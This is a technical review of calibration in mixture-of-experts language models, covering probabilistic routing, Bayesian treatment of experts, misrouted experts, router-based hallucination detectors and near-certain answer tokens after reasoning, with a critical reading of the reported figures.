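If two expert selections are equally plausible, and the answer gets a probability of 0.95 with one and 0.55 with the other, the average is 0.75. Ordinary top-k routing uses only one selection, so it would give either 0.95 or 0.55. But nobody can compute the average over every possible selection, since Granite has about 77 million possible sets of eight experts in each layer.

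The first method puts a Gaussian distribution over the router scores. A small added network reads the token's vector u and produces a correction Δμ to the ordinary scores and a matrix L, which sets how much the scores vary and how they vary together:

$$\mathbf{l} = \mathbf{u}W + \Delta\mu(\mathbf{u}) + L(\mathbf{u})\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Training minimises log loss on the answers plus a penalty that pulls the correction towards zero and the variance of each score towards one. A standard deviation of one is large compared with the gap between nearly tied scores. In the example, independent noise of that size would put the third expert's score above the second's in 47% of draws. At test time, the method draws 35 sets of scores, applies the softmax to each, averages the resulting weights, and selects the k experts with the highest averages.

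The second method learns a temperature for each token and then draws k experts at random, as in the preliminary experiment. The selection is almost fixed at low temperatures and spreads over more experts as the temperature rises. Because training could drive the temperature to zero, the loss includes a −log T term that rewards higher temperatures. Either method adds about 1% to Granite's computation.

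Neither method carries out the average in the first equation. The Gaussian method averages the weights before selecting, so each layer still runs a single set of k experts. Li and Wicker acknowledge that this biases the selection, but accept it to limit computation. If the noise is independent and equally large for every expert, it doesn't change the ranking of the expected weights, and only the sampling error left after 35 draws can swap experts whose weights are nearly equal. The temperature method makes just one draw. Any improvement in calibration therefore can't come from averaging over answers that different experts would have given.

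### Results on multiple-choice questions

Li and Wicker first fine-tuned each model on a set of multiple-choice questions for three passes, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. This gave the plain top-k baseline. They then froze the whole model and trained only the new router networks, on ten layers, for up to ten more passes. For OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they used 5,000 questions for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. The table gives the OpenBookQA results:

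| Router | Granite accuracy | Granite ECE | Qwen accuracy | Qwen ECE | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top-k | 0.746 | 0.252 | 0.804 | 0.127 | 0.802 | 0.168 |
| Random selection, one fixed temperature | 0.716 | 0.107 | 0.817 | 0.102 | 0.808 | 0.146 |
| Dropout in the router | 0.734 | 0.037 | 0.798 | 0.064 | 0.794 | 0.103 |
| Gaussian over scores | 0.740 | 0.015 | 0.802 | 0.014 | 0.800 | 0.054 |
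| Learned temperature | 0.736 | 0.052 | 0.818 | 0.022 | 0.798 | 0.060 |

Dropout, an older technique, switches off a random part of the router's input in each of 35 passes.

The Gaussian method's headline reduction of 94% was on Granite, compared with 89% on Qwen and 68% on DeepSeek. Li and Wicker tuned the settings on Granite alone and then applied them to the other two models, which gave Granite an advantage. Still, the large reduction on Qwen shows that the method doesn't depend on tuning for each model.

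Accuracy hardly changed on OpenBookQA, but it changed more on some other datasets. In Li's results for Granite, the Gaussian method raised accuracy from 85.0% to 88.4% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, but lowered it from 55.0% to 49.4% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Calibration on MedMCQA improved despite this noticeable loss of accuracy, with ECE falling from 0.183 to 0.022.

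Small differences between the lowest ECE figures, such as 0.015 and 0.037 on Granite, may be due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 500 questions by chance alone. The difference between either Granite figure and 0.252 is far too large to be chance.

Some of the baselines' ECE values are too high to be explained by overconfidence alone. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't be more than one minus the accuracy. Plain Granite was right on 85.0% of SciQ questions, so overconfidence could account for an ECE of at most 0.150, but the reported value is 0.223. Qwen and DeepSeek also exceed their limits on SciQ, and Granite does so again on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions (0.201 against a limit of 0.118). Either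 the plain models were underconfident on many questions or some of the figures are wrong.

Random selection at one fixed temperature is the closest to a direct test of the claim about fixed selection, because it adds randomness with no further training beyond the choice of a temperature. It cut ECE by 58% on Granite, where accuracy fell by three points, but by only 20% on Qwen and 13% on DeepSeek. The learned methods did far better, but they also received up to ten extra passes of training, which ended early if the log loss on the validation questions stopped improving. The Gaussian method also learned a correction to the scores. Li and Wicker attribute the whole improvement to probabilistic routing, since the rest of the model was frozen. However, they didn't train the same correction without noise, which would be necessary to separate the effect of randomness from that of the extra training.

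### The stability and detection figures

Li and Wicker also report that their method improves routing stability by 38%, but they don't say how they calculated this. Their main table, which covers Qwen, has no gain nearly as large. At the highest noise level, the similarity rose by at most 15%, from 0.532 to 0.614. The 38% figure probably comes from Li's thesis, in which Granite's similarity rose by exactly 38%, from 0.650 with the plain router to 0.897 with the Gaussian one. The later paper gives 0.886 instead of 0.897, which makes the increase 36%.

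The Gaussian router made expert selection more stable in most of the tests, but the 38% gain on Granite at a noise level of 0.005 wasn't typical of the three models. At that level, similarity improved by 9% on Qwen and 6% on DeepSeek. At 0.010, it improved by 66% on Granite and 15% on each of the others. At 0.001, DeepSeek's selection became slightly less stable.

A third headline figure, 12%, is for detecting unfamiliar questions. Here the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar question gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, regardless of whether the model answers them correctly. The models were fine-tuned only on OpenBookQA, and the unfamiliar questions came from school science, medicine and law. This figure also matches a result in the thesis, where Granite's AUROC for distinguishing medical questions from OpenBookQA ones rose from 0.762 to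 0.853.

Li and Wicker tested several uncertainty scores taken from inside the router. For every router they used the entropy of the expert weights, which is high when the weights are nearly equal. For the Gaussian router they also used the total variance of the learned distribution. On Granite, the average AUROC was 0.652 for the plain router's entropy and 0.749 for the Gaussian router's variance. The gain was largest on the more distant subjects, from 0.679 to 0.844 on medicine and from 0.683 to 0.834 on law. It was smaller on hard school science, from 0.633 to 0.709. On easy school science the variance scored 0.609, no better than the plain router's entropy at 0.612. Qwen and DeepSeek showed the same pattern.

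Li and Wicker conclude that the variance is a better signal than the ordinary entropy of the model's predictions, but their tables compare it only with other signals from inside the router. Li did measure the entropy of the final next-token probabilities on the medical questions. With the Gaussian router, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.853, slightly above the variance's 0.844. With the plain router, it had an AUROC of 0.762, well above the 0.679 of that router's own entropy. On this test, the signals inside the router therefore offered no advantage over the final probabilities.

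The learned temperature was useless as a signal, with an AUROC of 0.512 on the medical questions. According to Li, training had driven the temperature down for every input despite the added loss term. If so, this router must have selected nearly the same experts as plain top-k, so randomness in the selection is unlikely to explain why its ECE on OpenBookQA was 0.052 instead of 0.252.

### Uncertainty in the experts' weights

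Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, left the router alone and treated the experts themselves as uncertain. Their method, Bayesian-MoE, starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned and applies a Laplace approximation to the second weight matrix in each expert. The idea is that the training data leave a weight uncertain if changing it barely affects the loss, and pin it down if the loss rises steeply. The approximation replaces each trained matrix with a Gaussian distribution centred on it,

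$$W_e \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(W_e^{\text{trained}},\ \Sigma_e\bigr), \qquad \Sigma_e = (F_e + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where F_e estimates how steeply the loss curves around the trained weights of expert e, and λ keeps the variances finite. For a new question, the method works out how far this uncertainty spreads to the scores of the possible answers:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{selected}} J_e(x)^{\top}\, \Sigma_e\, J_e(x)$$

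J_e(x) contains the derivatives of the answer scores with respect to the expert's weights. Averaging the answer probabilities over the spread in the scores lowers the confidence. With two possible answers whose scores differ by 4, a softmax gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.98. If the difference has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, the averaged probability is about 0.82.

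The sum covers only the experts that the ordinary router selected, so the selection is still fixed and as easily disturbed as before. Even so, Dialameh and colleagues report large improvements. On OpenBookQA, ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.058 for the same Qwen model that Li and Wicker used, and from 0.164 to 0.059 for DeepSeek-MoE. On a small version of Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which noun a sentence refers to, it fell from 0.312 to 0.031 for Qwen and from 0.326 to 0.025 for DeepSeek. An earlier method, Bayesian-LoRA, applies the same approximation to the added LoRA matrices instead of the experts and achieved most of the same reduction, with OpenBookQA ECEs of 0.064 for Qwen and 0.068 for DeepSeek. On MMLU, Qwen's ECE fell only from 0.140 to 0.115, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.101 to 0.115, although Dialameh and colleagues write in the text that Bayesian-MoE achieved the best ECE on every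 benchmark for DeepSeek.

There are reasons to distrust these figures. On the small Winogrande set, DeepSeek's accuracy is exactly 3.0 points above Qwen's under all six methods, and on a medium-sized set it is exactly 1.0 point above. When the paper tests models on benchmarks other than the one used for fine-tuning, each of DeepSeek's 30 accuracies equals its ordinary test figure multiplied by 0.95, 0.96 or 0.97, with one multiplier per benchmark and identical margins of error. Separate measurements would not produce such regular patterns. The paper describes its comparison methods as reported in earlier work, and it is unclear whether Dialameh and colleagues ran them again on these two models. Their results therefore add only a little to the case, even though the method's design is directly relevant.

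### Did the routing cause the overconfidence?

One result does link unstable routing to poor calibration. Li and Wicker applied the Gaussian method to different groups of ten layers in Granite and measured both the gain in similarity under noise and the resulting ECE on OpenBookQA:

| Layers modified | Gain in similarity | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 0.018 | 0.242 |
| Middle ten | 0.098 | 0.193 |
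| Last ten | 0.156 | 0.104 |
| Ten most easily disturbed | 0.216 | 0.015 |

Calibration improved as routing became more stable, and the same held for dropout and the learned temperature. This would be expected if unstable routing were to blame, but a larger change to the router could improve both stability and calibration without one causing the other. The layers also differ in depth, not just stability. In the experiments of Dialameh and colleagues, the early layers mattered most. Leaving the first quarter of Qwen's layers untreated gave an ECE of 0.135, compared with 0.066 for the last quarter. If those figures can be trusted, the best place to intervene depends on the method, so it is a poor guide to where the overconfidence began.

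Fine-tuning is a plausible alternative cause. If all of plain Granite's ECE on OpenBookQA came from overconfidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, 0.746 + 0.252 = 0.998, so it was practically certain of every answer and wrong on a quarter of them. Repeated training on 5,000 questions could easily produce that certainty, as it made older image classifiers overconfident when they memorised small data sets, but near ties at some tokens would not obviously do so. Dialameh and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA for at least 5,000 steps of four questions each, or about four passes through a set of that size.

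Successfully correcting an error is also weak evidence about its cause. Temperature scaling of the final scores often repairs most of a classifier's miscalibration, but that doesn't show that the final layer caused it. Li and Wicker didn't include this kind of scaling, though it would have been a natural comparison. (Their "Temp-Scale" baseline instead selects experts at random at a fixed temperature.) Dialameh and colleagues list temperature scaling among their baselines, but their main results have no row for it. A single temperature fitted to the answer probabilities might therefore have done as well as either method.

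The models are also small and fairly old for late 2026. The largest, DeepSeek-MoE, has 16.4 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Li and Wicker's tests required the models to reply with a single letter, so the results don't cover long answers or chains of thought.

Neither paper tested a dense model. The missing control is to fine-tune one of similar size on the same 5,000 questions and then add comparable noise to its feed-forward layers. If its ECE started as high as the mixture-of-experts model's and fell as far, fixed expert selection could not be the explanation, because a dense model has no experts to select.

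## Mixture-of-experts models compared with dense ones, and router signals as signs of error

The closest comparison of an MoE language model with a dense one is between two Qwen3 models, among the 80 models that Tao and colleagues tested. Which of the two is better calibrated depends on how confidence is measured and on whether the models reason at length before answering. Other researchers have looked in the router for signs that an answer is wrong and found signals that help to rank answers, but there is little evidence that these signals add information beyond what is available from the rest of the network.

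### Eighty models and three measures

Tao and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. Their prompt asked for a short explanation, with hedging words where the model was unsure, then an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. They took three measures of confidence from each response: the average token probability, the stated number, and a score for how certain the wording sounded. For the third, they removed the stated number and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate the response from 0 to 1. In the examples they gave this judge, an answer beginning "I think" scored 0.8 and "I don't know" scored 0.

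Hedging words did best on average, but their AUROC overstates how well small models convey uncertainty. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge tended to rate the resulting responses as uncertain. Many of these were also wrong. This helps explain why Qwen3-0.6B, which got 25% of the questions right, had a higher AUROC on this measure (0.763) than Qwen3-32B (0.705).

Larger models generally had lower ECE. For the dense Qwen3 models without long reasoning, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.663 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.228 at 32 billion. This seems to be because accuracy rose from 25% to 70% while stated confidence stayed at about 90%. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and this sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 at every size.

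Accuracy also explains most of the benefit of reasoning mode, in which Qwen3 writes a long chain of thought before answering. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.228 to 0.099, but it also raised accuracy from 69.7% to 84.1%, more than enough to account for the change. The ECE figures therefore give little support to Tao and colleagues' claim that reasoning improves confidence estimates without needing higher accuracy. AUROC supports the claim better, since it rose from 0.689 to 0.733 for stated confidence and from 0.688 to 0.791 for token probability.

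Some of the improvement may come from excluding responses. On average, Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence, and reasoning models often ran out of space before answering. If this happened mostly on hard questions, dropping those responses would have made the reasoning models look more accurate and better calibrated. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model, has a recorded accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4.1, which suggests the two were not scored on equally hard questions.

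The effect of post-training on calibration depends on how confidence is measured. Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved all three measures at every size of Qwen3, but their full results contradict this. The ECE of token probability rose in all six models that they also tested in a base version, for example from 0.324 to 0.418 in Qwen3-4B. The ECE of the stated number fell in all six, and that of hedging words rose in the two smallest and fell clearly only in the three largest. The improvement was therefore mostly in the confidence expressed in the models' answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training harmed the calibration of answer-letter probabilities, which agrees with the token-probability results and removes much of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

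### The Qwen3 pair

Qwen3-30B-A3B is an MoE model with about 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. Qwen3-32B is dense. Tao and colleagues write that the MoE model was better calibrated with and without long reasoning, as measured by hedging words, but their own figures agree only for long reasoning:

| Mode and measure | MoE ECE | Dense ECE | MoE AUROC | Dense AUROC |
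|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation, hedging words | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.748 | 0.705 |
| Short explanation, stated number | 0.264 | 0.228 | 0.733 | 0.689 |
| Short explanation, token probability | 0.269 | 0.149 | 0.733 | 0.688 |
| Short explanation, agreement between samples | 0.155 | 0.082 | 0.789 | 0.817 |
| Long reasoning, hedging words | 0.052 | 0.092 | 0.788 | 0.726 |
| Long reasoning, stated number | 0.068 | 0.099 | 0.794 | 0.733 |
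| Long reasoning, token probability | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.791 | 0.791 |

With a short explanation, the dense model had the lower ECE on every measure of confidence. With long reasoning, the MoE model had the lower ECE on hedging words and stated numbers, but the higher ECE on token probability.

These ECE differences partly reflect accuracy. With a short explanation, the MoE model answered 66.2% of questions correctly and the dense model 69.7%. Accuracy plus ECE for the stated number is 0.926 for the MoE model and 0.925 for the dense one, so the two were probably equally confident and differed in ECE because the dense model got more questions right. With long reasoning, the MoE model was more accurate (86.1% against 84.1%), and that two-point difference accounts for about two thirds of its advantage in the ECE of the stated number.

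The MoE model's higher AUROC on hedging words and stated numbers is harder to dismiss because it appears in both modes. But the dense model, Qwen3-32B, ranked its answers better when confidence was measured by agreement between samples. Qwen3-32B is also a weak baseline for hedging words. With long reasoning, their AUROC falls steadily with size among the larger dense models, from 0.787 in Qwen3-4B to 0.726 in Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-4B thus matches the MoE model's 0.788 without any routing. It is also the closest dense model in parameters used per token, so it is arguably the fairer comparison.

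Two dense models can differ almost as much as this pair. With long reasoning, the ECE of hedging words was 0.068 in the dense Qwen3-8B and 0.092 in the dense Qwen3-32B. Comparing a single pair can't separate the effect of architecture from this ordinary variation between models, even with thousands of questions. Tao and colleagues call for more matched pairs.

There seems to be no newer matched pair of models that varies architecture and reasoning mode together. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reports how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy in grading students' answers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B had a lower ECE than the ordinary version on chemistry explanations (0.142 compared with 0.197), but a higher ECE on two sets of short answers (0.161 compared with 0.126, and 0.198 compared with 0.132). The MoE model gpt-oss-120b had an average ECE of 0.100, compared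 with 0.157 for the other large models, but those models differ from it in much more than architecture.

### When another set of experts would have done better

Changing the route inside one model avoids comparing models with different training. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B. Each model solved hard competition mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. At each token, they replaced the experts the router had chosen in one layer with another set of the same size, left everything else unchanged, and recomputed the probability of the solution's next token.

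They tried 32 alternatives for each token. To generate them, they added random noise to the router's scores and took the top k, drawing only on the 32 experts with the highest original scores. They then grouped the tokens by the average probability across the alternatives. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were:

| | Confident (above 0.9) | Ambiguous (0.5 to 0.9) | Fragile (0.5 or less) |
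|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best choice | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

A better set of experts requiring equal compute existed for about 59% of all tokens. The improvement was only 0.2 percentage points for confident tokens but averaged 20.4 points for fragile ones. The fragile-token gap was 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in the middle layer. In the last layers of the other three models, it ranged from 11.8 points in GPT-OSS-20B to 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Changing the experts therefore matters mainly for a few uncertain tokens.

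Yoon and colleagues blame the way routers learn. Let C be the log loss on the next token, s_j the router's score for expert j, g_j that expert's weight, and h the layer's output. For a fixed selection of experts, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_h C \cdot \bigl(E_j(x) - h\bigr) & \text{if the layer ran expert } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

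Training raises an expert's score if moving the output towards that expert's vector would lower the loss. It can do this only for experts that the layer ran, so the loss on a token doesn't reflect whether an unused expert would have done better. Training also includes a term that spreads work evenly over the experts, but this term depends on how often the router uses each expert, not on what the unused ones would have produced.

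The gap overstates how badly the router chooses, because the best set is picked in hindsight. Suppose two wordings are equally good, so the model should give each a probability of 0.5. Some sets of experts will happen to favour one wording and some the other. Whichever wording the solution contains, a search through 32 sets will probably find one that gives that wording more than 0.5, but using that set would not make the model better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the actual token was a matter of chance.

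The rankings fit this explanation. On fragile tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time but among the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% and 30.3% for a set picked at random. We would expect this pattern if the router makes a reasonable middle choice and the alternatives are noisier.

To test whether better routing was achievable, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, on about 2,200 correct solutions per model. Whenever a token's log loss exceeded 0.1, they sampled other sets of experts and trained the router toward the best set if it lowered the loss. On 90 problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, the chance that at least one of K attempts would succeed rose slightly for most values of K, in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. But on solutions written by the original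 model, the average probability of the actual next token stayed at about 90% after the update. The retraining achieved only a small part of the improvement that the hindsight search suggests.

Yoon and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and their update could make it worse. It trains only on correct solutions, so it rewards higher probability on tokens that led to a right answer and has no wrong solutions on which to lower confidence.

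Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, apply a similar idea to rare facts, without retraining. They measured how much removing each expert raises the loss on difficult tokens, and added a small bonus to the router scores of the experts whose removal did the most harm. They also moved part of the expert budget to the layers that matter most for difficult tokens. Across three benchmarks of factual accuracy and three MoE models, accuracy rose by 3.1% on average, while the total number of experts in use stayed the same. This supports the view that some wrong answers come from poor routing rather than missing knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the models' confidence was right.

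### What router scores reveal

If poor routing causes some errors, the router's scores might help to detect them. But the scores, uW, are a linear function of u, the token's vector as it enters the router. A linear detector that reads the scores computes a weighted sum (uW)a, which equals u(Wa), a weighted sum of the coordinates of u. A linear detector that reads u could therefore, in principle, find anything that one finds in the scores.

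Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) report measurements in *RouteVerify* that agree with this. They gave models solutions to reasoning problems and asked whether the latest step was correct. In eight MoE models, a linear classifier trained on the router's scores separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. The same kind of classifier reached 0.84 to 0.92 on the vectors entering the router. One given only the words of the step reached 0.74, so the router scores contain information about correctness beyond the choice of words.

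Du and colleagues then tested whether router scores influence the model's verdict. They ran the same text twice, once with router scores recorded on a correct step from another problem and once with scores recorded on a wrong step. If the scores influenced the verdict, the second run should have moved the model further towards judging the step incorrect. Changing the scores at one layer made no detectable difference in any of nine models, and changing them at every layer made a detectable difference only in GPT-OSS-20B. Replacing the full vector after an MoE layer produced the expected difference in eight of the nine. Router scores therefore seem to reflect information about errors that reaches the verdict mostly by other paths.

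### A detector built on router signals

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, built a detector called InnerExpert that flags false or unsupported content, token by token, while the model writes. Two of its signals express intuitive ideas of doubt. One is router entropy, which Li and Wicker also tested, and the other is expert similarity, which is meant to be low when the chosen experts disagree:

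$$H = -\sum_{i} g_i \log g_i, \qquad \text{sim} = \sum_{i,j \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i\, g_j \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

Here g_i is the router's weight for expert i and **e**_i is its output vector. Weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 give an entropy of 0.95, and four equal weights give 1.39. The similarity formula depends on the chosen experts' total weight as well as on how much they disagree. If all their outputs are identical, the formula gives 0.81 when their weights add up to 0.9, but only 0.25 when they add up to 0.5.

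The other router signals measure how varied each expert's outputs have been and how evenly the answer so far has used the experts. Fonseca and colleagues added two signals that dense models also have, one from the hidden vectors and one from attention. This gave 1,360 numbers per token for OLMoE-1B-7B and 4,470 for Gemma 4 26B. They trained five kinds of classifier on these numbers and scored each answer by its highest token score.

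The training data came from 2,318 questions about news events of 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question twice, once with a passage of evidence and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, then marked the unsupported words. In a check of 200 answers, its labels matched a human annotator's 86.5% of the time. The test data were 365 news questions from 2026 and 200 questions from each of four other datasets.

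The baselines included methods that compare several sampled answers, simple scores such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and HaluNet, a trained detector that uses token probabilities and hidden vectors but no router signals. Here AUROC measures how well a score ranks false answers above sound ones. The table gives the average over the five test sets:

| Signal or detector | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
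|---|---|---|
| Router entropy alone | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert similarity alone | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Hidden-vector score alone | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Semantic Energy (compares five samples) | 0.866 | 0.475 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert, boosted trees | 0.882 | 0.912 |

For single tokens, InnerExpert's best averages were 0.762 on OLMoE and 0.753 on Gemma, compared with 0.639 and 0.551 for the best single-signal baselines.

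These results give little support to the idea that high router entropy signals an error. Router entropy was barely better than guessing on OLMoE, and on Gemma it tended to be lower for incorrect answers than for correct ones. Li had also found router entropy to be a weaker signal than the entropy of the final probabilities, though for detecting unfamiliar questions, not errors. Any useful information must come from combining many signals, and the combination was only slightly better than HaluNet. Fonseca and colleagues didn't train the same classifiers without the router signals, so it is unknown how much those signals contributed.

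Even a direct comparison of that kind can mislead. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers using artificial right-or-wrong labels. They generated the labels from the classifier's confidence alone, so routing signals could add nothing. A small neural network still appeared to gain from the routing signals in 308 of 600 tests. They traced the false gains to using accuracy to decide when to stop training, which left the comparison network, which had no routing signals, poorly fitted. Using log loss instead removed all the false gains.

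A more serious weakness in the test of InnerExpert is that the models were given evidence for half of the answers. In the training data, 85.4% of Gemma's answers without evidence were false or unsupported, compared with 13.3% of those with evidence. A detector based only on whether the model had received evidence would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on those answers and about 0.80 on OLMoE's. The test sets have the same design. Four of them contain 200 answers of each kind, and in two of those four the evidence was the reference answer itself.

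The length of an answer could indicate whether Gemma had evidence. In the published examples, Gemma often replied with a name or a number when it had evidence and with a sentence or two when it did not. Several router signals accumulate over the answer, so a longer answer will tend to show more varied use of the experts. Measures of how evenly Gemma used its experts had AUROCs of up to 0.884 on their own, and part of that may reflect length. Testing the detector only on answers given without evidence would show how much of its score remains.

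Some of the OLMoE AUROCs are also imprecise because the model was so often wrong. On three of the five test sets, only 19 to 22 of its 400 answers were correct. The detector also made generation about 3 times slower on OLMoE and 2.5 times slower on Gemma, whereas HaluNet added 10% or less to generation time.

### From ranking to probability

An AUROC of 0.912 means that the detector usually ranks false answers above sound ones, not that an answer with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being false. Fonseca and colleagues report no ECE, but their F1 results show how much ranking and calibration can differ. F1 requires a fixed threshold and combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers that get flagged. On Gemma, the boosted trees had the best AUROC of the five classifiers, but their average F1 was only 0.553, compared with about 0.68 for flagging every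 answer.

The threshold probably failed because they chose it on the same answers used to train the final classifier. Boosted trees can fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes their scores more extreme on that data than on new questions. A threshold suited to those scores will miss many false answers to new questions, even if the classifier still ranks answers well.

Taking the highest token score would also distort the probabilities of a perfectly calibrated token detector. If ten tokens each had an independent 10% chance of being false, the highest score would be 10%, but the chance of at least one false token would be about 65%.

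To turn such scores into probabilities, a developer has to fit a curve from score to observed error rate on separate, labelled answers. If 60% of the held-out answers with scores near 0.8 are false, the system should report a 60% chance of error for new answers with that score. A curve that always rises corrects the probabilities without changing the AUROC. The correction holds only while new questions resemble those used for the fit. If the detector is partly responding to evidence or length, a change in either could undo the correction.

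## Why the answer token is nearly certain after reasoning

A reasoning model predicts its answer from the question and the argument it has just written. After an argument that ends in favour of option A, the letter A is nearly certain to come next, whether or not A is right. The answer-token probability therefore mostly measures how clearly the text reached a conclusion. Experiments on Qwen3 models support this account. They also help explain why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise accuracy while leaving the model as overconfident as before.

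### One chain and all possible chains

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, treat the chain of thought z as a hidden variable, much as Li and Wicker treat the selection of experts. For a question x and an answer y, the marginal answer probability is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

The answer-token probability is the last factor, P(y | x, z), for the one chain the model sampled. The sum runs over every possible chain, so nobody can compute it exactly, though sampling can estimate it. The sum also differs from the probability the model gives when it answers without a chain, so switching reasoning off does not recover it.

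Suppose a question has two options, and 60% of the chains support A while 40% support B. After each chain, the model gives the supported option a probability of 0.99. The marginal probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, but any single run shows 0.99 for either A or B.

Now suppose that across many such questions, the option favoured by most chains is right 59.8% of the time. The marginal probability is then perfectly calibrated. A single run picks the majority's option 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, so it is right on 0.6 × 0.598 + 0.4 × 0.402 = 52% of the questions. Its confidence is 0.99 on every question, so its ECE is 0.99 − 0.52 = 0.47.

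Entropy shows where the uncertainty has gone. An even choice between two options has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The entropy of the answer splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(Y \mid x, Z) + I(Y; Z \mid x)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the chain is written, and the second is the uncertainty about which answer the chain will lead to. In the example, the total is 0.97 bits and the first part is 0.08 bits. Writing the chain therefore resolves more than nine tenths of the uncertainty, and the answer token's probabilities can reflect only the rest.

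The formula allows P(y | x, z) to take any value from 0 to 1. If a chain ends with A and B both still plausible, the model could give them 0.6 and 0.4. A chain can also justify higher confidence in an answer, for example by solving an equation and checking the solution by substitution. The ideal confidence is the chance that this answer is right, given the question and this chain. *CALIBER* (2026), which concerns stated confidence, likewise separates the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that a finished answer is right. The answer token's probability, however, is the chance that the model will write a particular letter next, and training on ordinary text tends to make the model write the letter that the preceding argument supports.

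### When most chains share a mistake

The marginal probability can be badly calibrated too. If the model misreads "at least" as "exactly" in 95% of the chains and concludes the wrong answer B, the marginal probability of B is about 0.94. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines the extreme case, a self-consistent error, as one where the model's default answer and 15 sampled answers are all wrong and have the same meaning.

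Reasoning seems to make wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning using the same weights. For each problem with at least two wrong answers among eight samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random would match. If five answers are wrong and four are identical, this chance is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

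The measure was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 8B model, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on MATH-500, which contains competition problems, and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard science questions with four options. Reasoning also left fewer problems with wrong answers, and these were presumably harder. But the measure still rose in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems where both modes made at least two errors, with a median increase of 0.124. The measure covers only wrong answers, which reasoning makes rarer, so we can't infer from it whether the marginal's ECE goes up or down.

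The marginal can also be underconfident, as it was for the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on mathematics with step-by-step reasoning. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a small plurality of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the same problems and overconfident on a harder set. Averaging over chains restores the uncertainty that a single run doesn't show, but whether the resulting probability matches accuracy depends on the model and the questions.

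### Near certainty in almost every run

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured how often a single run ends with the model nearly certain of its answer. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks that end in a one-word or one-letter decision: answering everyday questions with five options (CommonsenseQA) and classifying messages as safe or unsafe (OpenAI Moderation). They sampled 64 runs for each question and recorded the probability of the final decision token.

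The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in between 94.6% and 99.9% of the runs, but the models were far less accurate than that. The smallest model answered only 67.5% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly, yet the token's probability exceeded 0.99 in 97.6% of its runs on the training questions. Yaldiz and colleagues report the same pattern for right and wrong answers.

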